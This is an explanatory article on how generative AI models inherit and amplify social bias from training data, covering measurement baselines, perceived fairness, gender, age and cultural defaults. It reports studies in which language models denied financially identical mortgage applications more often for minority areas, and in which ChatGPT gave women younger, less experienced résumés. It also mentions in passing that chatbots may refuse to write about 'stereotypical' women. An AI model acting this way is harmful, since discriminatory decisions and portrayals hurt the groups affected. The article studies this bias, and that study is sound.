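# Social bias that generative AI learns from its training data, and what users judge to be fair

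## How generative AI learns from data, and what counts as social bias

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from examples and uses them to produce new text, images or other content. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text by predicting what comes next. A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description. Both kinds learn from texts and images that people made, so the examples reflect people's knowledge and also their habits, such as who appears in pictures of surgeons, what a wedding looks like and which political arguments come up most often. A generative model can reproduce those habits and can also amplify them. Researchers study the result as social bias, a systematic difference in how a model portrays or treats social groups, measured against a stated baseline. Much of the disagreement over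 whether a given model is biased is about which baseline to use.

### From training data to a finished model

Older machine-learning systems mostly sorted or scored things, such as by giving an application a risk score. Klenk explains in *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) that generative models learn the structure of the data itself, so they can produce new samples that resemble it. They need an enormous number of examples, and developers take most of them from the web. In *Fairness & Privacy in an Age of Generative AI*, Xiang (2024) describes this training data as typically uncurated, meaning nobody has gone through it item by item to decide what belongs.

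In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns from the examples. A language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually followed. Text-to-image models usually learn to remove random noise that the training program has added to captioned images, using the captions as a guide. A model that does this well can generate a new image from pure noise and a new caption.

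A small example shows why this would teach a model about men and women. Suppose that "The engineer said that" is followed by "he" in three cases out of four and by "she" in the fourth. For each example, the training program calculates a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word. If the model gives "he" a probability of *p* and "she" the rest, its average penalty is −0.75 log *p* − 0.25 log(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* is 0.75. So the model minimizes its penalty by matching the proportion in its data. It also learns that "the engineers" goes with "were" and not "was", because the penalty is calculated the same way for grammar and social habits.

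More complete data would not remove the habit. Xiang points out that even a model trained on every image in the world would learn from a world in which men hold most leadership positions and women do more than their share of the housework. *BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark that compares eight text-to-image models, found a pattern that leans towards discrimination, in which how rarely a group appears depends on the subject of the picture. A group that was merely rare in the training data should be rare in every kind of picture, so this finding suggests that the data also carry stereotypes and people's habits about what they record.

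Post-training follows pretraining and shapes how the model responds. Often people rank sample outputs, and the model learns to produce outputs like those ranked high. Developers increasingly look to this stage for gains in capability, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international expert assessment. The raters have their own opinions, and Xiang notes that their ratings inevitably build a particular view of the world into the model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, argue that each stage of training could amplify, preserve or dampen a bias, and that no theory yet predicts which. A developer who wants women to appear in a certain share of the generated pictures of a profession cannot achieve this just by using the same share in the training data.

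### What the prompt leaves open

Most prompts leave many details unspecified. "A robot and its pet in a tree", an example from *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (2022), does not specify what kind of animal the pet is or where the viewer sees the tree from. Similarly, "a photo of an engineer" does not specify the engineer's gender. A portrait can rarely leave gender open the way a novel can, so the model must fill it in from patterns it learned in training. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the examples of "a doctor", which may consistently produce a man in a white coat, and "a wedding cake", which may always produce a tall, tiered, white cake. When a scene includes two people, the model's guesses can create a hierarchy between them. *Is the Elephant Flying?* (2022) warns that "doctor talking to a nurse" might yield mostly male doctors and female nurses.

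Users can specify the traits they want in a prompt. Xiang tried this in October 2023 with Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of text-to-image models. The prompt "judge" produced a stern man in a black robe and a white wig. "East Asian female judge" produced a smiling woman in a white robe, with jewellery and make-up, and what looked like sliding doors in place of the Western columns. Single pictures can't show how often this happens, but these illustrate how requesting one trait can add others that the user didn't request. Companies sometimes alter the prompt themselves. When OpenAI's image model DALL-E 2 returned mostly white men for "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. Biderman and colleagues object that this left the underlying bias intact.

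The same prompt can lead to many different pictures, and the program generates one of them at random, so one picture cannot establish a bias. Suppose women are 25% of the engineers in the training images. A model that matched its data perfectly would still produce four men in a row about 32% of the time, and eight in a row about 10% of the time. Auditors, the researchers who test models systematically, therefore generate many pictures and count who appears in them. *BiasIG* uses eight for each prompt, and *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) used 500 for each combination of prompt and occupation. If such a count found women in 10% of the pictures of engineers from a model trained on these images, we would still have to decide how biased that is.

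### Three baselines, three scores

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, define the bias of an attribute as the probability of its presence in the observed distribution minus its expected proportion in a reference distribution:

bias = share in the output − share in the baseline

Three common baselines for measuring bias are equal shares, real-world statistics and the training data. If the workforce in the invented case is 20% female, the same set of pictures gets a different score against each baseline.

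| Baseline | Women in the baseline | Women in the output | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 10% | −40 points |
| Real-world statistics (hypothetical workforce) | 20% | 10% | −10 points |
| Training data | 25% | 10% | −15 points |

The simplest test compares a model's output with equal shares, because the auditor needs no outside figures. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) used this test on 50 pictures for each of 30 professions, treating a one-to-one ratio of men to women as unbiased. A model that showed the hypothetical workforce exactly as it is would score −30 on this test.

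Real-world statistics avoid that result but have other problems. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) scored the same 8,000 pictures against both parity and workforce statistics. Four versions of Stable Diffusion made the pictures from prompts that named no gender. Between 96% and 97% of the engineers were men. Women are 16% of engineers in the American labour statistics they used, so the share of women in the pictures was 12 to 13 points below the workforce figure and 46 to 47 points below parity. The right figure for "cleaner" was much less clear. Women are about 29% of janitors and about 89% of maids and housekeepers. Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46% but warned that it should be treated cautiously. Women appeared in 8% to 20% of the pictures of cleaners, which is 9 to 21 points below the figure for janitors and 69 to 81 points below the figure for maids and housekeepers.

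Changing the baseline can reverse the direction of a bias. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) tested commercial image models with gender-neutral prompts, using an evaluation tool from Contreras's own company. In professions with a female stereotype, 22.5% of the pictures showed men. That is far too few if the baseline is equal shares, but slightly too many if it is the American workforce in those professions, which was 17.0% male on average. The workforce baseline is also open to a moral objection. *FairT2I* (2025), which proposes a method for rebalancing images, offers employment statistics as one possible target but cautions that they often reflect discrimination at work and unequal access to education.

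The training data serve a different purpose as a baseline, because they separate bias already in the data from bias the model adds. *The Bias Amplification Paradox* compares the percentage of women in the generated pictures of an occupation with the percentage in training images whose captions mention that occupation. If the invented model had shown women in 25% of its pictures, its score here would be zero, and the remaining distance from parity would be inherited bias, which is bias in the output that comes from a matching pattern in the data. The further drop from 25% to 10% is bias amplification. Zhang and colleagues' algebra shows that this 15-point gap between data and output stays the same whichever outside reference an auditor prefers. But a score of zero doesn't mean a model is fair, since it can reproduce badly skewed data accurately.

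Statistical methods can produce any of these scores, but they cannot determine which baseline a developer should aim for. Proportional, uniform and substantive equality imply different baselines.

### Harm by portrayal and harm by decision

Representational harm lies in how a model portrays a group, and it differs from the harm of being refused a loan. Xiang cites a 2023 analysis by Bloomberg in which women made up 3% of the generated pictures of judges, although 34% of American judges were women. The concern is that many such images, seen by many people, could affect ideas about who should be a judge, even though no particular judge lost a post because of them.

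Allocational harm arises when a system affects who gets a job, a loan or some other good. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small, openly available language models real American mortgage applications to approve or deny. Each model received every application twice, with the same income, debts and loan amount but different neighbourhood data. One version described an area with a large minority population, and the other described a mostly white area of similar relative income in the same metropolitan region. Three of the four models denied the minority-area version significantly more often. The gap was widest for Hispanic areas in New York, where one model denied 54.7% of the applications, compared with 34.0% of the financially identical applications from mostly white areas. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, showed almost no gap in its decisions, but when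 it denied both versions it usually listed more reasons against the minority-area one. The decisions were simulated, but the design isolates the effect of the neighbourhood well.

For years, scholars of AI fairness worked mostly on allocation. In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) explain that the real cases of the time, such as credit scoring and hiring, involved allocation, and that questions of distribution are easy to quantify. Portrayal is a much more pressing concern for generative systems because they exist to convey meaning. Engelmann and Susser doubt that making portrayals accurate is the cure. Many groups have no fixed boundary against which to check a picture, members disagree about who may judge it, and an accurate portrayal can still help to keep a group in a low position. That last point counts against treating real-world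 statistics as the neutral baseline.

One of these harms can also lead to the other. Xiang imagines a manager who uses a language model to write staff reviews, and the model calls women "good team players" and men "strong leaders". If someone uses those reviews to decide on promotions, the portrayal can affect who gets promoted.

### Measured bias and perceived fairness

An audit compares outputs with a baseline, while perceived fairness is how fair users judge an output or a system to be. Users can judge a system unfair even if it passes an audit, or fair even if it fails one.

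Bias in training data can go unnoticed. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* reports three experiments in which 769 participants looked at the training pictures of a prototype system for recognising facial expressions. In one version, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. Most participants said they noticed no bias. They tended to suspect bias only when they saw the system make more mistakes with one group than the other.

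Perceived bias can also rise while the model stays the same. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with the same version of ChatGPT about an economic question. Some of them first read a warning that its training data leaned towards sources from the party they opposed. The warning raised the share who afterwards called ChatGPT biased against their own side, among both Democrats and Republicans. The experiment does not show that the model was neutral.

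Self-interest also affects these judgments. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) told workers on an online job platform that an algorithm had passed or failed them for a valuable qualification, but assigned the results at random. Those who passed rated the algorithm as fairer, and passing or failing affected ratings more than learning whether the algorithm's error rates differed between demographic groups.

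Users and auditors sometimes apply different standards to the same figures. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people about an imaginary system for detecting cancer in patients of two races. When participants had no sign that the task was harder for one group, they preferred a system with equal accuracy for both. When they learned that models trained separately on each group had reached different accuracies, such as 88% and 78%, they tended to judge a system that kept the difference as fairer than one that removed it. An auditor testing for equal accuracy would have marked the system that kept the difference as biased. The participants came largely from technical mailing lists and student housing and were rating a medical classifier, so their preference may not apply to generated pictures of engineers.

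## How bias passes from data to model: the case of gender

The same stereotype can appear on the web and in a chatbot's answers even if the chatbot did not learn it there. Human raters may have introduced it during post-training, or the wording of the test may have produced it. To show that a model inherited a gender bias from its training data, a study has to meet three conditions:

- It measures the pattern in the data from which the model learned.
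- It measures the same pattern in the model's output.
- It rules out other sources, above all post-training.

Studies of commercial chatbots usually meet only the condition on output, because companies keep their training data secret and the public can use a chatbot only after it has gone through post-training.

Changing the training data gives the most direct evidence that bias passes from data to model. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a procedure for swapping the gender of pronouns in pretraining documents that mention certain professions. Language models are better at working out whom a pronoun refers to when its gender fits the stereotype of the profession. If that advantage shrinks in a model trained on the altered documents, and nothing else has changed, the original pronouns must have caused at least part of it. But pretraining is expensive, so most researchers look for correlations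 in existing models.

### Models with public training data

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) comes closest to meeting all three conditions by observation. It follows two families of open language models, OLMo 2 and Pythia, through their training. It compares how often each model favours a stereotype with how strongly the stereotyped words go together in that model's own training text. The measure of association is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

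PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities that each word appears in a passage, and P(a, b) is the probability that both do. Suppose "nurse" appears in 10 of every 10,000 passages and "she" in 1,000. If the words appeared independently, about one passage in 10,000 would contain both. If four passages do, the words appear together four times as often as expected by chance, and their PMI is log 4. A PMI of zero means no association.

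The models' bias correlated positively with these scores. The correlation rose early in pretraining, while the models were getting better at predicting words, and post-training largely preserved it. This timing suggests that models pick up stereotypes as part of learning the language. However, some other property of the words, such as how common they are, could explain part of the correlation.

*Guilt by Association* (2026) helps rule out other sources. It looked at the probabilities that four base models, which have gone through pretraining but not post-training, gave to female and male words before producing any text. In all four, a concept that people associate with one gender raised the probability of words for that gender. Neither human raters nor the random choice of words could have caused this. But the experiment doesn't measure the pattern in the training data, so it meets two of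 the three conditions.

For images, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) meets the conditions on data and output. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million captioned images. The study counted how often each concept appeared with women and with men, and used the counts to predict gender bias in two models trained on this collection or similar data: Stable Diffusion and CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a caption. A simple linear prediction accounted for 60–70% of the bias. Some of the rest may come from indirect associations. If a word rarely appears with women but often appears with a second word that is common with women, the model may still link the first word to women. The study found nothing conclusive about race, because too few concepts appeared with people who weren't white.

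A model can also inherit the overall gender bias of its training data without reproducing the data's pattern for each term. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined speech translation systems that have to choose between masculine and feminine forms. Their training data leaned masculine overall, but none of the systems closely followed the gender each term most often had in that data. They seem to have learned a general preference for masculine forms instead.

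### Women's ages online and in ChatGPT's résumés

Stereotypes about age, unlike most others, can be checked against facts. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, analysed about 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube, using 3,495 occupational and social categories such as "doctor" and "neighbour". For the Google and Wikipedia pictures, hired workers judged the gender of each face and placed it in an age band. Women looked younger than men by 0.37 of a band on Google and 0.71 on Wikipedia. The workers may have shared the stereotype, so the researchers also used pictures of celebrities whose ages are public. In these, the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men on IMDb, just over five years younger in Google Images and just over three on Wikipedia.

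In American census data from 2009 onwards, working women and men do not clearly differ in age. No census data give both age and gender for individual occupations, so the researchers matched 867 of their categories to census occupations and compared whole industries. In production and services, women were older than men in every census year examined, but Google's pictures showed the men as older. In management, sales and resources, the age gap in Google's pictures was larger than the census gap in any of those years. According to the abstract, the gap is starkest for occupations with high status and pay. That trend exists but is weak, with correlations of only about 0.1.

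People can pick up the pattern from search results. In an experiment with 459 Americans, those who had found a picture of a woman for an occupation guessed that its workers were younger, by 5.5 years on average, than did those who had found a picture of a man for the same occupation.

The researchers used nine language models to examine text. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, categories more strongly associated with men also tended to be associated with older ages, with a correlation of 0.87. The other eight models showed similar patterns. Because the researchers measured the text only through the models, these results are good evidence about the models but weaker evidence about the text.

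The researchers then had ChatGPT, using GPT-4o mini, write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations in June 2024. For 34,560 of these, the prompt included a name. Half the names were female and half male, and the researchers had matched them for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. The women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years later and had 0.9 years less relevant experience. When ChatGPT chose the name and gender itself, the age gap was 1.3 years.

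ChatGPT also scored every résumé from 1 to 100. Scores rose with age, and rose faster for men, so older men scored highest, although young women outscored young men. The differences were small, with fitted scores for both sexes between roughly 94 and 98. ChatGPT had written these résumés itself and had given the men more experience. The analysis held the occupation and name constant but not the rest of the résumé, so older men may have scored higher partly because their résumés were stronger. The mortgage experiment described earlier avoided this problem by submitting the same finances twice for each applicant.

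The study clearly meets the condition on output, but only partly meets the condition on data. OpenAI's training data probably overlap with these sources, but nobody outside the company can check, and most of the evidence is pictures, whereas a résumé is text. The study also doesn't rule out post-training as a cause. Guilbeault and colleagues leave the causes to future research, but suggest they may include the entertainment industry's hiring habits or the large majority of men among contributors to Reddit and Wikipedia. In Stanford's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*, Guilbeault calls the causal explanation "likely complex".

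The paper describes ChatGPT as amplifying the bias, but the paper's data cannot show that the bias is greater in ChatGPT's output than in its training data. The gap in the résumés is smaller than any of the gaps among celebrities, and the gap in ChatGPT's training data is unknown.

### Female animals in children's stories

Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, chose talking animals because nothing about a talking bear indicates its gender. They gave six language models a line to complete in up to three sentences, such as "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving". They varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the place (farm, kitchen, river or store) and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the text is. The models wrote 23,800 stories in total. The researchers then used software to find the pronouns that referred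 to the animal.

| Who wrote the stories | Female | Male | Neutral or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 34.3% | 62.0% |
| OLMo 3 | 3.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 40.2% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8% | 65.2% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 62.7% | 35.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.2% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| All six models | 2.2% | 40.6% | 57.2% |
| People | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |

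The last row comes from 1,327 people who completed almost the same line in an earlier survey. They were mostly readers of *The Pudding*, an online magazine, so they don't represent the public. The paper reports that the models were six times less likely than people to write a female character. But the survey used only the river setting, where 2.8% of the models' animals were female, so the gap there is slightly less than fivefold. The models also wrote fewer male characters by the river (31.6%) than people did.

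Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers have encouraged neutral language to avoid bias. That could explain why the models called many animals "it", but it doesn't fully explain the ratio of male to female animals. People in the survey wrote roughly three male animals for every female one. If the models had started from the same ratio and replaced "he" and "she" with "it" at the same rate, the ratio would have stayed at three to one. Instead, it was about eleven to one in the models' river stories and about nineteen to one across all their stories. Either the models replaced "she" at a much higher rate than "he", or they were already more male-centred than the people in the survey.

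UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) describes Walsh's earlier analysis of 300 popular children's books. The majority of the 13 most common animals in those books were usually male. Frogs and wolves were male more than 90% of the time, but cats, ducks and birds were female slightly more often than male. The models did not reproduce these exceptions in their stories, where only 7% of cats were female and 96% of birds were gender-neutral.

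The male default therefore resembles what people write, but the near absence of female characters does not. The study meets only the condition on output, because the researchers mostly could not inspect the training data and used the books and the survey in its place. It also gives a reason to suspect that post-training affects characters' gender. GPT-5.1 wrote male characters in 65.2% of its stories and GPT-4o in 40.2%, although both come from OpenAI. Finkley and colleagues think post-training probably contributed to such differences, but they can't rule out differences in the pretraining data or model design.

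### How post-training can change the result

OLMo 3's developers publish the model at several stages of training, so researchers can examine the effects of post-training directly. Gadhia (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked the model at each stage for stories about invented people, giving their occupation and education. When the prompt did not specify gender, each successive stage of post-training raised the odds that the person would be a woman. Women made up a larger share of the model's characters than of the American workforce, except in heavily male-dominated occupations. Yet in the animal stories, a model from the same family wrote more than three male characters for every female one, so the effect of post-training on human characters with jobs may not extend to animal characters.

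Gadhia's result and the finding in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* that post-training largely preserves bias can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Suppose post-training doubles the odds that the model shows a woman in every occupation. An occupation shown as 10% women would rise to about 18%, and one shown as 50% women would rise to about 67%. The model would show more women overall, but the occupations would keep their order, so a study that correlates the model's associations with its training text could find almost no change. A model can therefore inherit the pattern of which jobs are more female, while its overall share of women comes partly from post-training.

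*Bias after Prompting* (2025) compared open models before and after instruction fine-tuning, a form of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, and also found no substantial change in their gender biases. The occupational stereotypes of one model, Llama 3 8B, matched American labour statistics. This is weaker evidence that the model learned its stereotypes from its training data than a match with that data would be.

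### Warmth and competence

Stereotypes about character are harder to check than stereotypes about jobs or ages. Psychologists often describe them in terms of warmth (how kind and trustworthy a group seems) and competence (how capable it seems). A familiar stereotype is that women are warm and men are competent. Wölfle and Schmuck (2026) looked for these stereotypes in ratings, stories and images from ChatGPT models. According to D.L. Lee, in *Are Bots More Biased Than Humans?*, the gender differences they found in ChatGPT's output were stereotypical and larger than those in content people produced.

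This comparison between ChatGPT and people meets the condition on output and adds a human baseline, but it can't show why ChatGPT's stereotypes are stronger. The web might contain stronger stereotypes than people express in a study, pretraining might exaggerate those on the web, or post-training might add more. Wölfle and Schmuck argue that correcting the models won't be enough as long as the training data are biased. That is plausible, but this comparison doesn't test it.

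In In-Mind's *Blaming the biased bot?*, Wölfle points out that no census measures how warm or competent women and men are, so it is hard to tell whether a model reflects society's gender roles or exaggerates them. The article does cite an older study of the search engine Bing, which found that searches for traits such as "sensitive" more often returned pictures of women, while searches for traits such as "intelligent" more often returned pictures of men. This matches the stereotype, but the search results are only a stand-in for ChatGPT's training data.

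### Whether polite answers mean the bias is gone

Open prejudice has become less common in chatbots, so counting offensive answers is no longer a good test of bias. Current chatbots rarely say that women belong at home, and they may refuse to write about "stereotypical" women. Gadhia found that post-training can make a model show a higher share of women than the workforce has. These changes support part of the argument that developers have largely solved the problem and that researchers who still find bias are relying on artificial tests.

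*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025) describes models that pass direct tests of social bias but still connect groups with stereotypical words. Its indirect test adapts the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how quickly people pair groups with attributes. For example, a model might have to pair the names Julia and Ben with words such as "home" and "work". *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found that explicit bias fell as models grew and learned from more data, while implicit bias, measured by indirect tests, rose. Methods for aligning models with human values suppressed explicit bias effectively but had limited effect on implicit bias. This is consistent with models inheriting bias from their training data, since a larger model with more data can learn more of the associations in that data.

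Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, measured how models process a task rather than which answers they give. They studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and counted the tokens (pieces of text) in those steps, much as the human test records reaction times. In one condition, they told the model to put men with career and women with family, then asked it to place a name such as "Steve". In the other, they reversed the instruction. They used 20 wordings of the prompt and ten pairs of categories, including three about gender: career and family, mathematics and arts, and science and arts.

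Four of the five models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B) used significantly more tokens in all three gender tests when the instruction went against the stereotype. For o3-mini, the increase averaged 53% across the ten tests, while the effects were smaller for DeepSeek-R1. The same happened when models had to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, which suggests that unfamiliar pairings of any kind take more tokens. The result therefore fits with learned associations, but using more tokens is not the same as giving a biased answer, and the experiment doesn't show that it led to unfair decisions.

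Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the fifth model, showed the opposite pattern, using more tokens when the instruction agreed with the stereotype: about 67 more in the career and mathematics tests, and about 48 more in the science test. Its reasoning often mentioned the Implicit Association Test by name, and Lee and Lai think its safety training probably caused the reversal. They add that its remarks about bias do not explain the pattern, because it used fewer tokens under the instruction that went against the stereotype, even though it recognised the test more often there. The study is limited as evidence that models inherit bias from their training data, because it measures a pattern in the models' processing but not in the data, and Claude's result suggests that post-training can reverse the effect.

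Some evidence supports the objection more directly. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* found that turning on step-by-step reasoning significantly reduced bias in some classes of model on an indirect test covering fifteen stereotypes. This is compatible with Lee and Lai's result, since a model might need more steps to go against a stereotype and still give a less biased answer. The finding also means that indirect bias can change after pretraining.

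Post-training can also create new biases. PsyPost's *Efforts to make AI inclusive accidentally create bizarre new gender biases* explains that the psychologist Valerio Capraro and colleagues tested versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o because they suspected that training for inclusion had side effects. In-Mind reports that the models cast women in stereotypically masculine roles more readily than men in feminine ones, and that GPT-4 condoned violence more readily when a woman attacked a man than when the roles were reversed.

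Newer models are not always less biased. In the animal stories, GPT-5.1 was more likely than the older GPT-4o to make a character male and less likely to make one female. A filter for offensive language would have flagged nothing in GPT-5.1's stories.

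## Cultural bias and whose norms become the default

A prompt for a festival, a favourite food or a polite email can leave open whose customs the answer should follow, just as prompts can leave gender open. Cultural bias is a tendency to fill that gap with the values, images or style of one society. It differs from a lack of knowledge about other societies. A model that suggests Christmas whenever someone mentions a festival may still be able to describe Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, in detail. Naming a country in the prompt helps to tell the two problems apart. If the answer becomes accurate, the default was at fault, but if it stays wrong, the model may lack the knowledge.

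### How web text produces a default

Some languages and countries supply far more web text than others. According to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), 49.5% of websites used English in August 2026 and 6.0% used Spanish, the next most common language. Hausa, one of Nigeria's largest languages, accounted for less than 0.1% in W3Techs' *Usage of Hausa as content language broken down by top level domains* (2026). However, OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates shares of pages rather than sites, and gets about 20% for English and 19% for Chinese.

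Language is also a poor guide to which country a text comes from, since many Nigerians write in English. Web addresses are often no better. Developers often train models on copies of the web made by Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, and in one of its 2025 crawls, 55% of page addresses had general endings such as .com, which don't identify a region. Counting datasets by origin is more direct. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* cites an analysis of more than 1,800 datasets, most of them from Europe and North America. Creators in Africa and South America accounted for less than 0.2%.

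These gaps seem to affect what models produce. *Implicit bias in digital health* found that language models reproduced the health attitudes of internet users, and of people in countries with high internet use, more accurately than those of other people. Such countries also tend to be richer, so the correlation does not separate the effect of web coverage from that of wealth.

How people write about their own customs may matter as much as how much they write. An American describing a wedding to other Americans has no reason to call it an American wedding. The phrase "Zambian wedding" is more likely to appear when someone is explaining the event to foreigners, as in a travel article. If so, a model asked about a "wedding" would tend to draw on the customs of whichever society writes most, while one asked about a "Zambian wedding" would tend to draw on outsiders' descriptions.

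*InsideOut* (Wan, Chen and Chang, 2025) found a pattern that fits this explanation. Five language models wrote scripts in which a reporter interviews local people in one of ten countries, and another model judged whether the reporter sounded like an insider or an outsider. GPT-4o's reporter sounded like an outsider in 6.5% of the American scripts, 59.8% of the Zambian ones and 72.5% of those set in Papua New Guinea. The words that set the American scripts apart included "inclusion" and "individualism", while those for Papua New Guinea included "tribes" and "ceremonial".

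In a preliminary test, giving GPT-4o relevant passages from Wikipedia or Reddit did not help, so missing facts are probably not the main cause. Instructions about fairness narrowed the gap between countries, but mostly by making the reporter an outsider everywhere. With the most elaborate method, GPT-4o's outsider share rose from 0% to 80% in the American scripts and from 81% to 98% in the Papua New Guinean ones. The bias score improved even though the reporter did not sound more local in any country.

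### Placing a model on a map of values

Researchers often measure a model's default by giving it questions from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about religion, family and politics for decades. The best-known example is Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, which appeared in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in 2024. The method has four steps:

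1. Take ten survey questions. They cover happiness, trust, respect for authority, petitions, the importance of God, national pride, homosexuality, abortion, national goals and the qualities children should learn.
2. Reduce each country's average answers to two scores. One runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and gender equality. The other runs from traditional to secular values. The two scores give the country a position on a map.
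3. Ask the model the same questions, telling it to answer as "an average human being" or in similar words, and place its average answers on the map.
4. Measure the straight-line distance *d* between the model and each country:

d = √[(x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²]

For example, a model at (3, 1) and a country at (−1, −2) would be 5 units apart.

Tao and colleagues compared the cultural values expressed by five OpenAI models with those of 107 countries and territories. All five models leaned towards self-expression values and were closest overall to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. The training text could explain this, but so could the English prompts, the values of an American development team or the human ratings used in post-training. The study did not test these explanations against each other.

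Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test with twelve models, including several from China. Ten gave enough answers to appear on the map, and all ten were in its self-expression half. Their exact positions were much less reliable. Changing the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units, which is as far apart as some countries are. For 42% of model-question pairs, rewording and random sampling caused more variation than the typical difference between models. This is a good reason to distrust a ranking of the models, but a weaker reason to doubt their shared lean toward self-expression, because models with the same default will differ little from one another.

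Nguyen and Ahmad also question whether training data explain the lean, because three Qwen models, trained heavily on Chinese text, fell in the same half of the map as the American ones. However, the researchers asked every question in English, and the language of a question can change the answer. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models rated a case of depression as more severe, and were more likely to recommend a therapist, when the case was described in English rather than Chinese.

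### Whether naming a country closes the gap

Tao and colleagues then told the models to answer as someone born and living in a particular country. GPT-4o's average distance from the survey fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its answers improved for 71% of countries and territories. For Jordan, the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But for Finland, which GPT-4o had matched almost perfectly by default, the distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) found the same general improvement in five models with downloadable weights, though some distance remained.

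In the newest test, *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) compared four much more recent models with surveys from 40 countries, including Nigeria. They asked each model to estimate what share of a population would choose each answer, first for "a population of adults" and then for a named country. Their map uses a different scale from Tao and colleagues', so only the relative changes are comparable.

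| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Average lag behind latest survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.53 | 0.15 | 4.5 years |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 7.0 years |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 6.0 years |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.62 | 0.24 | 4.7 years |

Naming the country removed 61% to 71% of the distance, compared with 35% for GPT-4o in the older study. Part of the difference may come from the new way of asking. Still, the result suggests that these models can represent most countries' values much more accurately than they do by default. The defaults are also not a neutral average of the world. The midpoint of all the countries was only 0.40 units from the average country, closer than any model's default was.

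"Western" is only a rough description of these defaults. When Daryani and colleagues compared each model's default with its answers for named countries, Argentina and Uruguay were among the five closest countries for all four models, and the United States for three. Their sample included no Nordic countries, so they could not check the earlier match with Finland.

The amount of web text alone does not explain the remaining errors. Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were among the five countries the models placed least accurately, though most of them have languages with plenty of text online. The models' answers also tended to fit older surveys, as the last column of the table shows. In ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically reproduced only 45% to 68% of the change. Daryani and colleagues warn that this can make a society's values at one moment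 look permanent.

### Local models and local stereotypes

If the default comes from training data, a model built in another country might have different stereotypes. A 2026 audit of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5, looked for such differences in the gender the models assign to workers. The researchers gave the models 20 Chinese sentences about each of 72 occupations and made them choose between the written pronouns for "he" and "she". They repeated each set of 20 sentences 1,000 times and compared the results with the Chinese census.

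Both models broadly followed the census but exaggerated some of its imbalances. Women are 73% of accountants in the census, for example, but Qwen chose "she" 92% of the time. DeepSeek gave women significantly less than their census share in 32 of the 43 male-majority occupations, and Qwen did so in 29. Qwen gave women significantly more than their share in 16 of the 29 female-majority occupations, but DeepSeek did so in only 4.

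For an occupation split evenly between men and women in the census, the fitted share of "she" was 43% for Qwen and 48% for DeepSeek, although DeepSeek's margin of error included 50%. Written Chinese often uses the masculine pronoun for someone whose gender is unknown, which could produce a shortfall like Qwen's even if the model had learned no gender stereotypes about jobs.

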